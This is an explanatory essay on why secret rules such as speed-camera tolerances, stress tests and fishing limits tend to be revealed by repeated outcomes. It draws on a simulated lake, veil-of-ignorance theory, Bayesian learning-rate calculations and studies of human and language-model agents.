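# Why hiding rules from learning agents fails once outcomes reveal them

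## Hidden rules as a safeguard, and the argument that they fail

Institutions that score, fine, pay or admit people often keep part of the rule secret. Lenders guard the formulas behind credit scores, tax authorities don't disclose what triggers an audit, and some police forces won't say how far above the speed limit a driver can go before a camera leads to a fine. These institutions usually say that people who knew the rule would adjust to it and defeat its purpose. A simple objection is that people who live under a rule for long enough see how it affects them and can work out the rule from those effects. The question of whether hiding a rule works comes up in economics, law, cryptography and computer science, and a small invented case illustrates most of it.

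### A lake with a secret limit

In GovSim, a test of cooperation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they all choose their catches privately and at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. *Social Priors* (2026) uses GovSim to study groups of language models over twelve simulated months. Whoever runs the lake could add a fine for any agent whose monthly catch exceeds a certain limit, and tell the agents that the limit exists but not what it is.

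Hiding the catch limit might protect the lake if the limit is higher than the sustainable catch. Agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each, because the 50 tons left in the water double back to 100. Suppose the limit is 12 tons per agent, to avoid fining honest boats when the dock scales are imprecise. If the agents don't know the limit and guess that it is the sustainable 10 tons, they catch 10 each and the lake stays full. If they know it and put their own catch first, they take 12 each. They land 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. They land another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they empty the lake, without any of them having been fined.

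The *designer* is the person or body that sets the rule and decides what to disclose about it. An *agent* is any participant, human or software, whose results depend on the rule and on its own choices. A *hidden rule* is a fixed mapping from actions to consequences that the designer knows but does not tell the agents, in this case the limit and its fine. An *outcome* is whatever an agent observes after acting, in this case the fish it landed and any fine it received. The same agents face the same situation every month and remember earlier months, so they are playing a *repeated game*. Economists would also call the fine schedule a *mechanism*, which is any rule that turns participants' reports or actions into allocations and payments.

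### Why designers hide rules

Speed cameras are the closest real-life parallel to the lake. In *Speed Camera Tolerance (211A/23)*, West Midlands Police told a member of the public that its fixed cameras have a tolerance above the posted limit, but withheld the figure. In its *Prejudice/Public Interest Test* (2023), the force said it feared that some drivers would start to drive at the tolerance instead of the speed limit, confident that nobody would prosecute them. The Week's *Speed camera tolerances* reports that nine forces refused to reveal their thresholds, while London's Metropolitan Police gave its own as 10% plus 3 mph, or 36 mph on a 30 mph road.

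The same worry extends beyond roads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could in theory use that finding, but books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), staff who modelled tax fraud worried that their model would lose its usefulness if its weights became public. One tax analytics lead was just as concerned that the office's own auditors might follow their idea of how the model worked and ignore its actual output.

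In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from doing more than the law asks to breaking it openly. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal line. Under a clear, machine-readable rule, the share was 41.1%, and the model's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. When the simulated regulator added random variation in its audits and a check on actual harm, fewer firms stayed just inside the line (38.0%), but slightly more used loopholes (12.6%, up from 11.4%). These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on a real industry. The gap between the vague and clear rules is smaller than one might expect. More than a third of the firms found the edge of the vague rule, even though they had only a noisy reading of their distance from it.

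This argument has played out publicly in bank regulation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital each must hold. The Fed used to publish a lot about its models, but not everything. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), writing as a Fed governor, defended that practice and compared full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. In his main example, from the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but keeping them in place in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. Barr takes this as a reason to withhold the remaining details, but the example also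 supports the opposite view, because the banks did this while the Fed was still withholding those details.

Another reason for caution about disclosure, regardless of how well secrecy works, is that publishing a secret rule is much easier than making a published rule secret again. When the Fed proposed to release its models, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that there would be no way to "un-disclose" them until the models themselves changed materially. The rest of the board was not persuaded, and on September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes meant to make the test more transparent. The vote was 6–1, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, and the Fed will now ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year.

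Claims that disclosing a rule would lead to gaming are not always credible. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a benefit than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously invites gaming only when four conditions hold: the rule measures a loose proxy for what the designer cares about, people can change what it measures, they gain more from the change than they lose, and the change leaves them no more deserving than before. The lake rule meets all four. "Under 12 tons" is a loose proxy for "no more than the lake can bear", any agent can adjust its catch, landing two extra tons takes little effort, and doing so does not help the fish stock. Many real rules fail at least one condition, so keeping them secret protects little. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers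 may cite gaming to hide bias or poor work.

### Three different secrets

So far the secret has been the rule itself, but a designer can also make the rule public and hide each agent's position under it. Suppose the limits are 14 tons for boats in the north harbour and 10 for boats in the south, and the agents vote on this scheme before anyone knows which harbour they will get. They all know the rule but not how it will affect them, a condition called a *veil of ignorance*. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a committee of two factions that must both approve a project, where nobody yet knows which faction will gain. They can approve it only while they are uncertain enough about who the winners are, and they gradually find out if they delay. Time can therefore lift this veil too, though it reveals people's own positions rather than the rule.

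The designer can also conceal the result of a random draw. Suppose the limit is public, the harbours are equal, and each month the designer weighs the catch of one boat in five, chosen by lot. The agents know the rule and the odds, but not which boats will be chosen that month. The draw is new each month, whereas the 12-ton limit was a fixed fact about the lake.

New York City assigns children to schools through a process that combines priority rules with random lottery numbers, and the city does not disclose the process to parents. Cofone and Strandburg report that officials justify this secrecy by citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game the system. But not knowing the priority rules is quite different from knowing them and not knowing a child's lottery number, so an argument that secrecy must fail for the rules may not apply to the lottery numbers.

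### The argument against secrecy

The argument concerns hidden rules. It needs six premises, given here with what each amounts to on the lake.

1. *The rule affects outcomes that agents see.* A catch above the limit brings a fine, and the agent receives the bill.
2. *The rule stays fixed long enough.* A fine in January is evidence about March only if the limit is still the same in March.
3. *The rival rules that matter to the agent produce different outcomes on the paths it tries.* An agent that wonders whether the limit is 10 or 12 tons can settle the matter by landing 11. At 11 tons one limit brings a fine and the other does not.
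4. *The agent can remember and infer.* It keeps track of past catches and fines, and draws the right conclusion from them.
5. *The agent gains by acting on what it infers.* Two more tons a month are worth having.
6. *The protection depended on the agent's ignorance.* The lake stayed full because the agents, unsure of the limit, stopped at 10.

If all six hold, the protection wears off even if the designer stays silent, because every fine, and every month without one, gives the agent information about the limit.

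Suppose an agent starts out thinking that every whole number of tons from 1 to 20 is equally likely to be the fishing limit. These probabilities, one in twenty for each candidate, are its *prior*. In the first month it lands 10 tons and isn't fined, so the limit cannot be below 10. Eleven candidates remain, each with a probability of one in eleven, and these revised probabilities are its *posterior*. The next month it lands 15 tons and is fined, which leaves five candidates, from 10 to 14. After two months and one fine, the agent has ruled out three quarters of the possible limits, even though the designer hid the real one.

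Designers know that outcomes can reveal a hidden rule. West Midlands Police (2020) in effect hid outcomes to protect a rule when it refused a request for detailed figures on recorded speeds. It reasoned that the public could have used the figures to establish exactly what tolerance applied at each site. The force added that further requests of the same kind would let drivers deduce "by a process of elimination" where the risk of being caught was low.

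Knowing the limit does no damage by itself, so the argument needs its last two premises to show harm. A scheme can depend entirely on ignorance. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) describes a firm with two divisions whose employees all believe that they are equally likely to face a bonus contract of 0 or of 4. With that belief they all choose the same action, and the firm does better than it could by announcing a separate scheme for each division. In fact, one division gets the lower bonuses and the other gets the higher ones. The gain depends on employees having no way to learn this, but they could learn it from a few paydays or one frank conversation with a colleague in the other division.

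More than a decade ago, Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since information about a classifier (a rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected) may leak, and outsiders can often learn the rule from the classifications themselves. A designer can prevent leaks, but a lender still has to tell applicants whether they got the loan. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) builds on this remark, adding that people who aren't told a firm's rule will still try to learn it and game it. The paper cites the mass of online advice on raising one's credit score, and a project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. These examples are evidence that people try to learn hidden rules and pool what they see, but they don't establish that people succeed.

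Economists have since generalized the idea. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), participants who use the same mechanism repeatedly may infer what its designer knows, which limits what the designer can achieve in the long run. A much older, related idea in cryptography is Kerckhoffs's principle, the advice to build a cipher that stays safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

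The argument depends on all six premises, and any of them can be false in a given case. Anyone who claims that a particular secret will not last therefore has to defend all six, while a designer who wants to keep it needs only one to be false. Hardt and colleagues leave room for such exceptions by writing "often", and they allow that further analysis may in some cases show secrecy to be necessary for classifying people well.

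## The veil of ignorance: not knowing your place and not knowing the rules

Withholding information is sometimes viewed more favorably than it is with secret scoring rules. Philosophers and economists have long argued that people choose fairer rules when they don't yet know what place they will have under them. This veil of ignorance hides people's places rather than the rules, and repeated play affects it differently than it affects a hidden rule.

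### Choosing before anyone has a boat

Suppose one of the five boats on the lake is bigger than the others, and the agents must agree on quotas before a lottery decides who gets it. The big boat burns less fuel per ton, so its owner makes a profit of $1,000 on each ton caught, while the owner of a small boat makes $500. The agents know all this, and they have two proposals for dividing the 50 tons that the lake can sustain each month.

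| Proposal | Big boat | Each small boat | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 10 tons, $10,000 | 10 tons, $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Unequal quotas | 30 tons, $30,000 | 5 tons, $2,500 | $8,000 |

The economist John Harsanyi supposed that someone choosing behind the veil has an equal chance of becoming anyone in the society and picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well off a person is. For five people, expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅) / 5, the group's average. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that this makes the chooser a utilitarian, with no special concern for the worst-off. If utility is proportional to income, the chooser takes the unequal quotas, which average $8,000 instead of $6,000. But an extra $1,000 usually matters less to someone who already has a lot. If utility grows with the square root of income,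 in thousands of dollars, equal quotas give a slightly higher average utility, 2.42 compared with 2.36.

The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the veil famous, expected people behind it to be more cautious. They would follow the *maximin* rule, comparing the worst position under each option and choosing the option where that position is best. On the lake, they would choose equal quotas whatever the odds of drawing the big boat, because the owner of a small boat would then make $5,000 instead of $2,500.

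Rawls's veil of ignorance hides the parties' place in society from them, but not the rules they are choosing between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties know nothing about their personal characteristics, their social circumstances or their own idea of a good life. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, and they choose from a list of rival conceptions of justice.

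With the secret 12-ton limit, by contrast, each agent knew its own boat and catch but not the rule that applied to it. A veil keeps self-interest out of the choice of a rule, whereas the designer of a secret limit wants to stop agents from exploiting a rule that somebody else has already chosen. Agents who don't know the limit can't judge whether it is fair, so they can hardly be said to have agreed to it. Agents behind the veil have to stay ignorant only until they have voted, while the limit has to stay secret every month.

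### Veil rules in law

Real decision-makers usually know who they are. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) examines how the law can still produce something like Rawls's veil. He defines a *veil rule* as one that suppresses self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain and who will lose from a decision. For example, a law might require an official who regulates the stock market to put her assets in a blind trust, so that she can't tell which decisions would make her richer.

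Vermeule distinguishes two methods. One keeps decision-makers ignorant of their own identity or attributes, as in Rawls's thought experiment or the boat lottery. The other, more common in actual constitutions, lets them know who they are but makes it hard to predict who will benefit. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. Members who vote for a raise know their own interests, but they don't know whether the money will go to them or to a rival who has taken their seat.

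Neither kind of uncertainty lasts. The first ends when people learn their place. After the boat lottery, for example, the owner of the big boat has a reason to reopen the quotas. The second ends when events show who gains. This does little harm in the case of congressional pay, because members have already voted on the raise by the time they know who will collect it. It matters much more for decisions that are supposed to hold for decades.

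One theory is that long-lived rules create a veil of ignorance by themselves, since people can't foresee their own distant interests. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason argued that even the rich should look after the rights of the poor, because within a few years their own descendants would be spread among the lowest classes. Vermeule doubts that this works very well. Many delegates still pursued the short-term interests of their states. People who care much less about the future than the present can rationally take a sure gain now and ignore a distant effect they can't predict.

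Later decision-makers are a further problem because they know how an old decision hurts them, and they can overturn it or interpret it so narrowly that it no longer constrains them. The original decision-makers may foresee this. In 1998, Republican senators considering the impeachment of a Democratic president might have held back for fear of setting a precedent that Democrats could use later. But Vermeule notes that they could also have reasoned that future Democrats would find a way around any precedent, so restraint would gain them nothing. Decision-makers can also limit the precedent they set. In *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances", so the majority had less reason to worry about how the ruling might later be used against its own side.

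A longer delay would make the veil thicker, but it would also make laws less suited to current problems. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would have little idea whom it would help, but they would also not know what problems the country would face by then.

### When the veil lifts

Some critics object that the agreement behind Rawls's veil is hypothetical and so can't bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replies that the thought experiment helps people work out what their existing convictions commit them to, and creates no new obligations. He still treats the agreement as permanent, and requires the parties to consider whether they could live with it. He calls the difficulty of living with it the *strains of commitment*. The parties shouldn't agree to principles they couldn't keep if they turned out to have the worst place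 in society.

Suppose a household on the lake needs $3,000 a month. Under the unequal quotas, the owner of a small boat earns $2,500 and can't keep the agreement, however sincerely they made it. Equal quotas pass the test. The owner of the big boat can live on $10,000, though they may regret missing out on the other scheme, which would have brought $20,000 a month more.

The economist Ken Binmore (2007) describes the distribution of advantage, seen from behind the veil, as a kind of lottery, and the losers of a lottery may not accept the result. In *Natural justice*, Binmore (2005) tries to reconcile Rawls with Harsanyi by identifying the environment that suits each of them. The crucial difference is whether an outside power enforces the agreement. If one does, the losers are stuck with their draw, and people behind the veil can gamble as Harsanyi's chooser does. Without such a power, the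 agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do. Otherwise a loser can reject the draw and demand a new bargain. The practical advice, according to the *Review of Natural Justice by Ken Binmore* (2024), is to set up rewards so that a fair outcome is stable even when everyone follows their own interest.

On the lake, equal quotas can be self-enforcing if the fishing goes on for long enough. Suppose the big boat can land up to 30 tons a month and a small boat up to 15. If the big boat's owner breaks the agreement and lands 30 tons while the others land 10 each, 30 tons of fish remain and grow to 60. All five boats then fish as hard as they can, and the big boat, with a third of the fleet's capacity, gets 20 of the 60 tons before the lake is empty. Its owner makes $30,000 in the first month, $20,000 in the second, and nothing after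 that. Keeping to the quota brings in $10,000 a month, so it pays better if more than five months remain. In a twelve-month season, cheating pays from the ninth month on, and small-boat owners who expect this have no reason to keep to their own quotas until then.

The unequal quotas also raise Binmore's other worry. Each small-boat owner earns half of what they would under equal quotas, and the four can refuse to observe any quota until they get a better one. The big boat's owner would lose $30,000 a month if the lake collapsed, so they have a strong reason to give way.

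To leave no one wanting another draw, the agents would have to pay every owner the same, about $5,560 a month, by allotting 5.6 tons to the big boat and 11.1 to each small one. But this makes cheating more tempting for the big boat's owner, who would earn more by breaking the agreement than from eight months of honest fishing. Removing the losers' grievance can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce against its strongest member.

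### Do people keep to the choice?

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tested this with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, and some members had much denser fields than others. The other three members were bots, though only the fourth study's participants knew that. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant had to choose its principle: collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the members who were worst off. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards. The researchers told all of them that a bigger personal harvest would earn a bigger bonus.

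In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. The researchers reported the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of choosing that principle (the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't) with and without the veil. The ratio was 9.3 in the first study, 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest, and 4.5 in the fourth. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that almost 75% of participants chose to help the worst-off behind the veil, compared with almost 25% without it. The same chart description also calls the second share about half of the first, so these figures are rough. Shares of 75% and 25% would give an odds ratio of 9, which is close to the first study's result but much larger than those of the two largest studies.

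The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants could still see charts of the outcomes. With only 235 people, the study can't rule out a moderate effect, but the result fits the idea that a veil works best when people understand the rules they are choosing between.

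After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field, told them their position, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative cases were people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose out by repeating it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the biggest total harvest. Of these, 29% of those who had chosen from behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 33% of those who had known their position. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept to their choice.

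People's reasons for their choices may explain why so many kept to them. Someone who helps the worst-off only in case they draw a bad field should stop once they draw a good one, while someone who helps out of fairness has a reason to continue. In the first study, Weidinger and colleagues found that mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for about 6.5%. In the second study, participants who had chosen behind the veil and mentioned fairness had nearly five times the odds of keeping to their choice when it put them at a disadvantage.

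This shows that people can stick to a choice made behind a veil for at least one decision after it is lifted. But that decision was hypothetical and came only minutes after the first. Nobody had to watch their losses mount month after month or see other people break the agreement. A single round also can't show whether the same people would keep holding firm. The follow-up result is equally consistent with two possibilities. If each person had an independent 66% chance of holding firm in every round, only about one in eight would last five rounds. If two thirds of people always held firm and the rest never did, the share would stay at 66%.

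### Language model agents behind a veil

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known fairness experiment with language models in place of students. In the original, by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five agreed on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own income class. The language model agents first did four practice rounds alone. Each agent picked a principle, drew an income class at random, and saw what it had earned and would have earned under the other principles. The groups then discussed the principles and voted on one that would determine everyone's payoff.

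Of the 33 groups of agents, 29 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, a compromise between Harsanyi's answer and Rawls's. Of the 34 human groups, 23 had done the same. The agents' results varied considerably with the model and also depended on the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups preferred to make the lowest income as high as possible, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree on anything.

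The experiment had no comparison group of agents that knew their income class in advance, so it can't show how much the veil contributed. It also ended soon after the vote. No 2025 or 2026 study found for this report has language model agents continue for many rounds after the veil lifts, so there is no direct evidence on whether they would keep to what they chose. Neuman proposes comparing models that have no assigned identity, models that know their place in a society and models that don't, but reports no results.

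An agent that already knows its place probably can't get back behind the veil by pretending. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models decisions about loans, promotions and the like, with the person's race and gender either stated or removed. When they asked the models to answer as if they didn't know those details, the answers moved further from those given when the details were removed. For GPT-4.1, the average gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Letting a model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details did work. The experiment concerned other people's traits, not the model's own position, but it suggests that designers can create a real veil more easily for software agents than for people. They could hold the vote on quotas among fresh copies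 that have no information about who will get which boat.

Such a vote will protect the lake only if it is binding. If a harbour authority fixes the chosen quotas for the season and sets the fine for exceeding them above the value of the extra fish, the quotas will hold even if all the agents know who has the big boat. But suppose the authority tries to hide the boats' sizes from their owners during the season, because it fears that the owner of the big one would overfish. The first haul of more than 15 tons would reveal who that is. A veil of this kind protects the designer only until the agents learn what it hides, and how long that takes depends on how much each outcome reveals.

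## How quickly outcomes reveal a rule

How long a rule stays hidden depends on how many rival rules the agent has to tell apart and how much an average outcome helps it do so. We can calculate both for the lake. To consider the learning separately from what happens to the fish, suppose for now that the harbour authority restocks the lake every month.

### When every excess brings a fine

Suppose the secret limit is one of 1,024 evenly spaced values between 0 and 20 tons, about 20 kg apart, and the designer fines every catch above it. The agent can find the limit fastest by starting in the middle and landing 10 tons. If it is fined, the limit is lower; otherwise, the limit is 10 tons or more. Either way, 512 candidates remain. Landing the middle value of the remaining range leaves 256 the next month, then 128, and so on. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the agent knows the limit after ten months. Doubling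 the number of candidates adds only one month, so the designer gains little by choosing an odd figure such as 12.37 tons. Even with a million possible values, the agent would need only 20 months to find the limit.

Agents who share their results can learn the rule faster. If ten of them land different catches in the same month, they split the range into eleven parts instead of two. They need only three months, because three such splits divide the range into 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 parts.

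Halving the range is quick but expensive, because about half of the tests bring a fine. At $4,000 a fine, ten tests cost about $20,000 on average. A small-boat owner who earns $500 a ton gains only $1,000 a month by landing 12 tons instead of 10, and would need 20 months to earn back the fines. But the owner doesn't need to know the limit to the nearest 20 kg, and could instead start at 11 tons and add one ton a month. If the limit is 12, the only fine comes in the third month, at 13 tons, and the owner then drops back to 12. By the end of the fourth month, the owner has earned as much, after the fine, as a neighbour who stayed at 10 tons.

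In general, an agent needs more rounds to find the limit with fewer fines. If it can afford only one fine, it has to try the 1,024 values one by one from the bottom, which can take 1,023 months. If it can afford two, it can climb in steps of 32 values until the first fine and then try the values in the last step one by one, which takes at most 62 months. If a single fine would ruin it, it may never test the limit.

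### When fines are rare

Most designers don't detect every offence. Suppose inspectors weigh only some catches, so a catch above the limit brings a fine with probability q and a legal catch never does. An agent that lands 15 tons every month wants to know whether that is over the limit. One fine proves that it is. A month without a fine is weaker evidence, because it happens with probability 1 if 15 tons is legal and with probability 1 − q if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each month without a fine multiplies the odds that the catch is over the limit by 1 − q.

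If q is 0.5, each month without a fine halves the odds, so seven such months cut them by a factor of 128. If q is 0.05, it takes 90 such months to cut them by a factor of 100.

| Chance of a fine for an excess catch (q) | Average wait for a fine if the catch is over the limit | Months without a fine that cut the odds a hundredfold | The same, for ten agents who share results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 7 | 1 |
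| 0.1 | 10 months | 44 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 months | 90 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 months | 459 | 46 |

The last column assumes that all ten agents have the same limit and land the same catch, and that inspectors choose each boat independently. Ten boats then produce 90 observations in nine months. If inspectors instead weighed every boat in the harbour in 5% of months and none in the others, ten agents would learn no more from a month without fines than one agent would, and they would still need 90 months. The recorded speeds that West Midlands Police refused to release would have given the public thousands of observations at once, as a very large pool of agents would.

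When fines are rare, a short game can easily end before outcomes reveal the rule. With q at 0.05, a twelve-month season without a fine only cuts the odds that an agent's catch is over the limit to 54% of what they were. An agent that began with even odds would still put the chance at 35%.

Rare enforcement can keep a rule secret and still fail to protect the lake. At q = 0.05, an agent that always exceeds the limit pays an average of $200 a month in $4,000 fines, while two extra tons bring in $1,000. An agent that knows how rare fines are can see that the extra tons are worth taking, whatever the limit is. To deter it, the designer would have to raise the fine above $20,000.

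### Information per outcome

The same reasoning works for any two rules that predict different outcomes. After each outcome, an agent multiplies its odds in favour of one rule by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that outcome under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the evidence from each round simply adds up. If the first rule is the true one, the average amount added per round is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two rules:

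D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of outcome x under the true rule, Q(x) is its probability under the rival, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The divergence D is zero if both rules give each outcome the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. Shifting the odds a hundredfold takes about ln 100 / D rounds, or roughly 4.6 / D. If the 15-ton catch is legal and q is 0.05, D is ln (1 / 0.95), or 0.051, which gives the 90 months in the table.

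The formula also shows how much a few errors slow learning. Suppose faulty scales lead inspectors to fine 1% of legal catches, while they still fine 5% of excess ones. A fine then no longer proves that the catch is over the limit, but only makes the odds of it five times higher. If the catch is legal, D drops to 0.025, and the agent needs about 186 months instead of 90. If the catch is over the limit, the agent needs about 112 months. Without the errors, it would have had proof after 20 months on average.

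Errors also slow the search for an exact limit. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats each test as a message sent over an unreliable channel. The natural target for the number of tests is log₂ n / C, where n is the number of candidates and C is the channel's capacity, the most information in bits that one outcome can carry. With perfect enforcement, C is 1 and searching 1,024 values takes ten tests. If one outcome in ten is wrong in either direction, C is 0.53 and the search takes about 19 tests. If four in ten are wrong, it takes about 344. If there are no false fines but an excess catch has only a 5% chance of being fined, it takes about 370.

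The agent also has to choose its tests differently when answers are unreliable, because it can't discard half of the range after each one, only consider that half less likely. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes testing the point that splits the posterior probability in half, instead of the midpoint of the range. On the lake, the agent would land the catch that it thinks has an even chance of being over the limit.

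Delayed results slow some kinds of learning more than others. Suppose each fine arrives three months after the catch. An agent that lands the same 15 tons every month needs 93 months instead of 90, because it can keep fishing while it waits. An agent that halves the range with each test must wait for each result before choosing the next test, so its ten tests take about 30 months.

### Predicting play without knowing the rule

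So far the agent has faced a fixed limit, but in a repeated game the other agents are learning too, and they change their catches as they learn. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players can still learn to predict one another. In their model, the game goes on forever and each player knows its own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays whatever maximizes its own expected payoff. A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. An opponent that learns changes its actions from month to month, but its strategy stays the same, so the other players have something fixed to learn about.

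The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that every event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's prior. This holds if each player starts with a *grain of truth*, a prior that gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Under absolute continuity, each player's forecasts of the rest of the game almost surely become as accurate as one likes. Because the players respond optimally to these forecasts, their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

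This result is about accurately forecasting what will happen, which doesn't require knowing the rule behind it. Two strategies that differ only after a history that never occurs lead to identical forecasts, so a player may never find out which one it faces. The theorem also assumes that players know their own payoffs, which isn't true of agents who don't know when they will be fined. One solution is to treat the designer as an extra player whose strategy is to fine certain catches. An agent that always lands 10 tons will then learn to predict correctly that it won't be fined, but it may never learn whether the limit is 10 tons or 12.

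Critics have mostly attacked the condition on priors. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) point out that it means the players agree on which events are possible, and offer a different proof that they believe casts doubt on the result's relevance. Sandroni and Werlang (1995) write in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the condition is quite harmless in a game with finitely many rounds, because it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game it is stronger, since it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

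For an example of such an event, suppose an agent that regularly exceeds the limit doesn't know how often this brings a fine, and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the true rate is 5%, the share of excess catches that bring a fine will settle at exactly 5% in the long run. The agent's prior gives any exact figure a probability of zero, so absolute continuity fails. But the agent still learns. After 100 excess catches and five fines, its estimate is 6/102, or 5.9%, and more catches will bring it closer to 5%. The online essay *fixed points in mortal population games* therefore goes too far in claiming that learning fails whenever the grain-of-truth requirement isn't met, because the requirement is sufficient for accurate forecasts but not necessary.

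Learning can fail when the prior excludes even an approximation of the truth. Suppose the limit is 12.5 tons, but an agent is certain that it is a whole number. The agent lands 12.4 tons without a fine, which rules out 12 and everything below it. Then it lands 12.6 tons and is fined, which rules out 13 and everything above it. No candidates are left, so the agent can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next. A sensible agent would start again with a longer list of candidates, but the theorem doesn't cover agents that revise their lists.

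### Agents that see only their own noisy payoffs

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) drops the assumption that players know their payoffs. It studies language model agents that see everyone's actions but only their own payoffs, which vary randomly around an unknown average. Kang argues that these agents don't reliably choose the best response to their beliefs, and behave more as if they picked one plausible explanation at random, in proportion to its probability, and treated it as true.

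Kang turns this into a procedure called *posterior-sampling best response*. Each agent keeps a list of strategies that its opponent might be using and a list of tables that might describe its own average payoffs, with a probability for each entry. In every round it goes through four steps:

1. It draws one opponent strategy at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. It draws one payoff table in the same way.
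3. It simulates each of its own candidate strategies against the strategy and payoffs it has drawn, and plays the next action of the one that does best.
4. It observes both players' actions and its own payoff, and updates the probabilities.

An agent that acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis does worse than one that weighs all of them, but the loss shrinks as the agent learns. Kang proves that, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss expected under the agent's own beliefs is at most 1 − Σp², where p is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis. This bound equals the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.5 for two equally likely hypotheses and about 0.02 at odds of 100 to 1, so the hundredfold shifts calculated above would make the random draw almost harmless.

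Kang then shows that the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires that each agent's lists include the truth and that the evidence eliminate every rival that would change the agent's decisions. Nachbar (1997) had objected to Kalai and Lehrer that players can't always both learn their opponents' strategies and respond optimally after every possible history. To address this, Kang follows a reply by Norman (2022), who asked for accurate forecasts and good responses only *on-path*, meaning in situations that actually arise in play. This approach still excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

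To test the theory, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five games:

- *Battle of the Sexes*: both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma*: each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate.
- *Promo*: two brands can take turns running promotions or start a price war.
- *Samaritan*: one player decides whether to help, and the other decides whether to work or shirk.
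- *Lemons*: a seller chooses the quality of a product, and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds. The prompt described a cooperative pattern of play and told the agents to strongly expect their opponent to follow it. Kang measured how often the agents followed the pattern in rounds 190 to 200. In one version the agents knew the payoffs, and in the other they saw only their own payoffs with random noise added. Kang compared posterior sampling with two simpler methods: asking the model for an action directly, and asking it to predict the opponent's next move before choosing.

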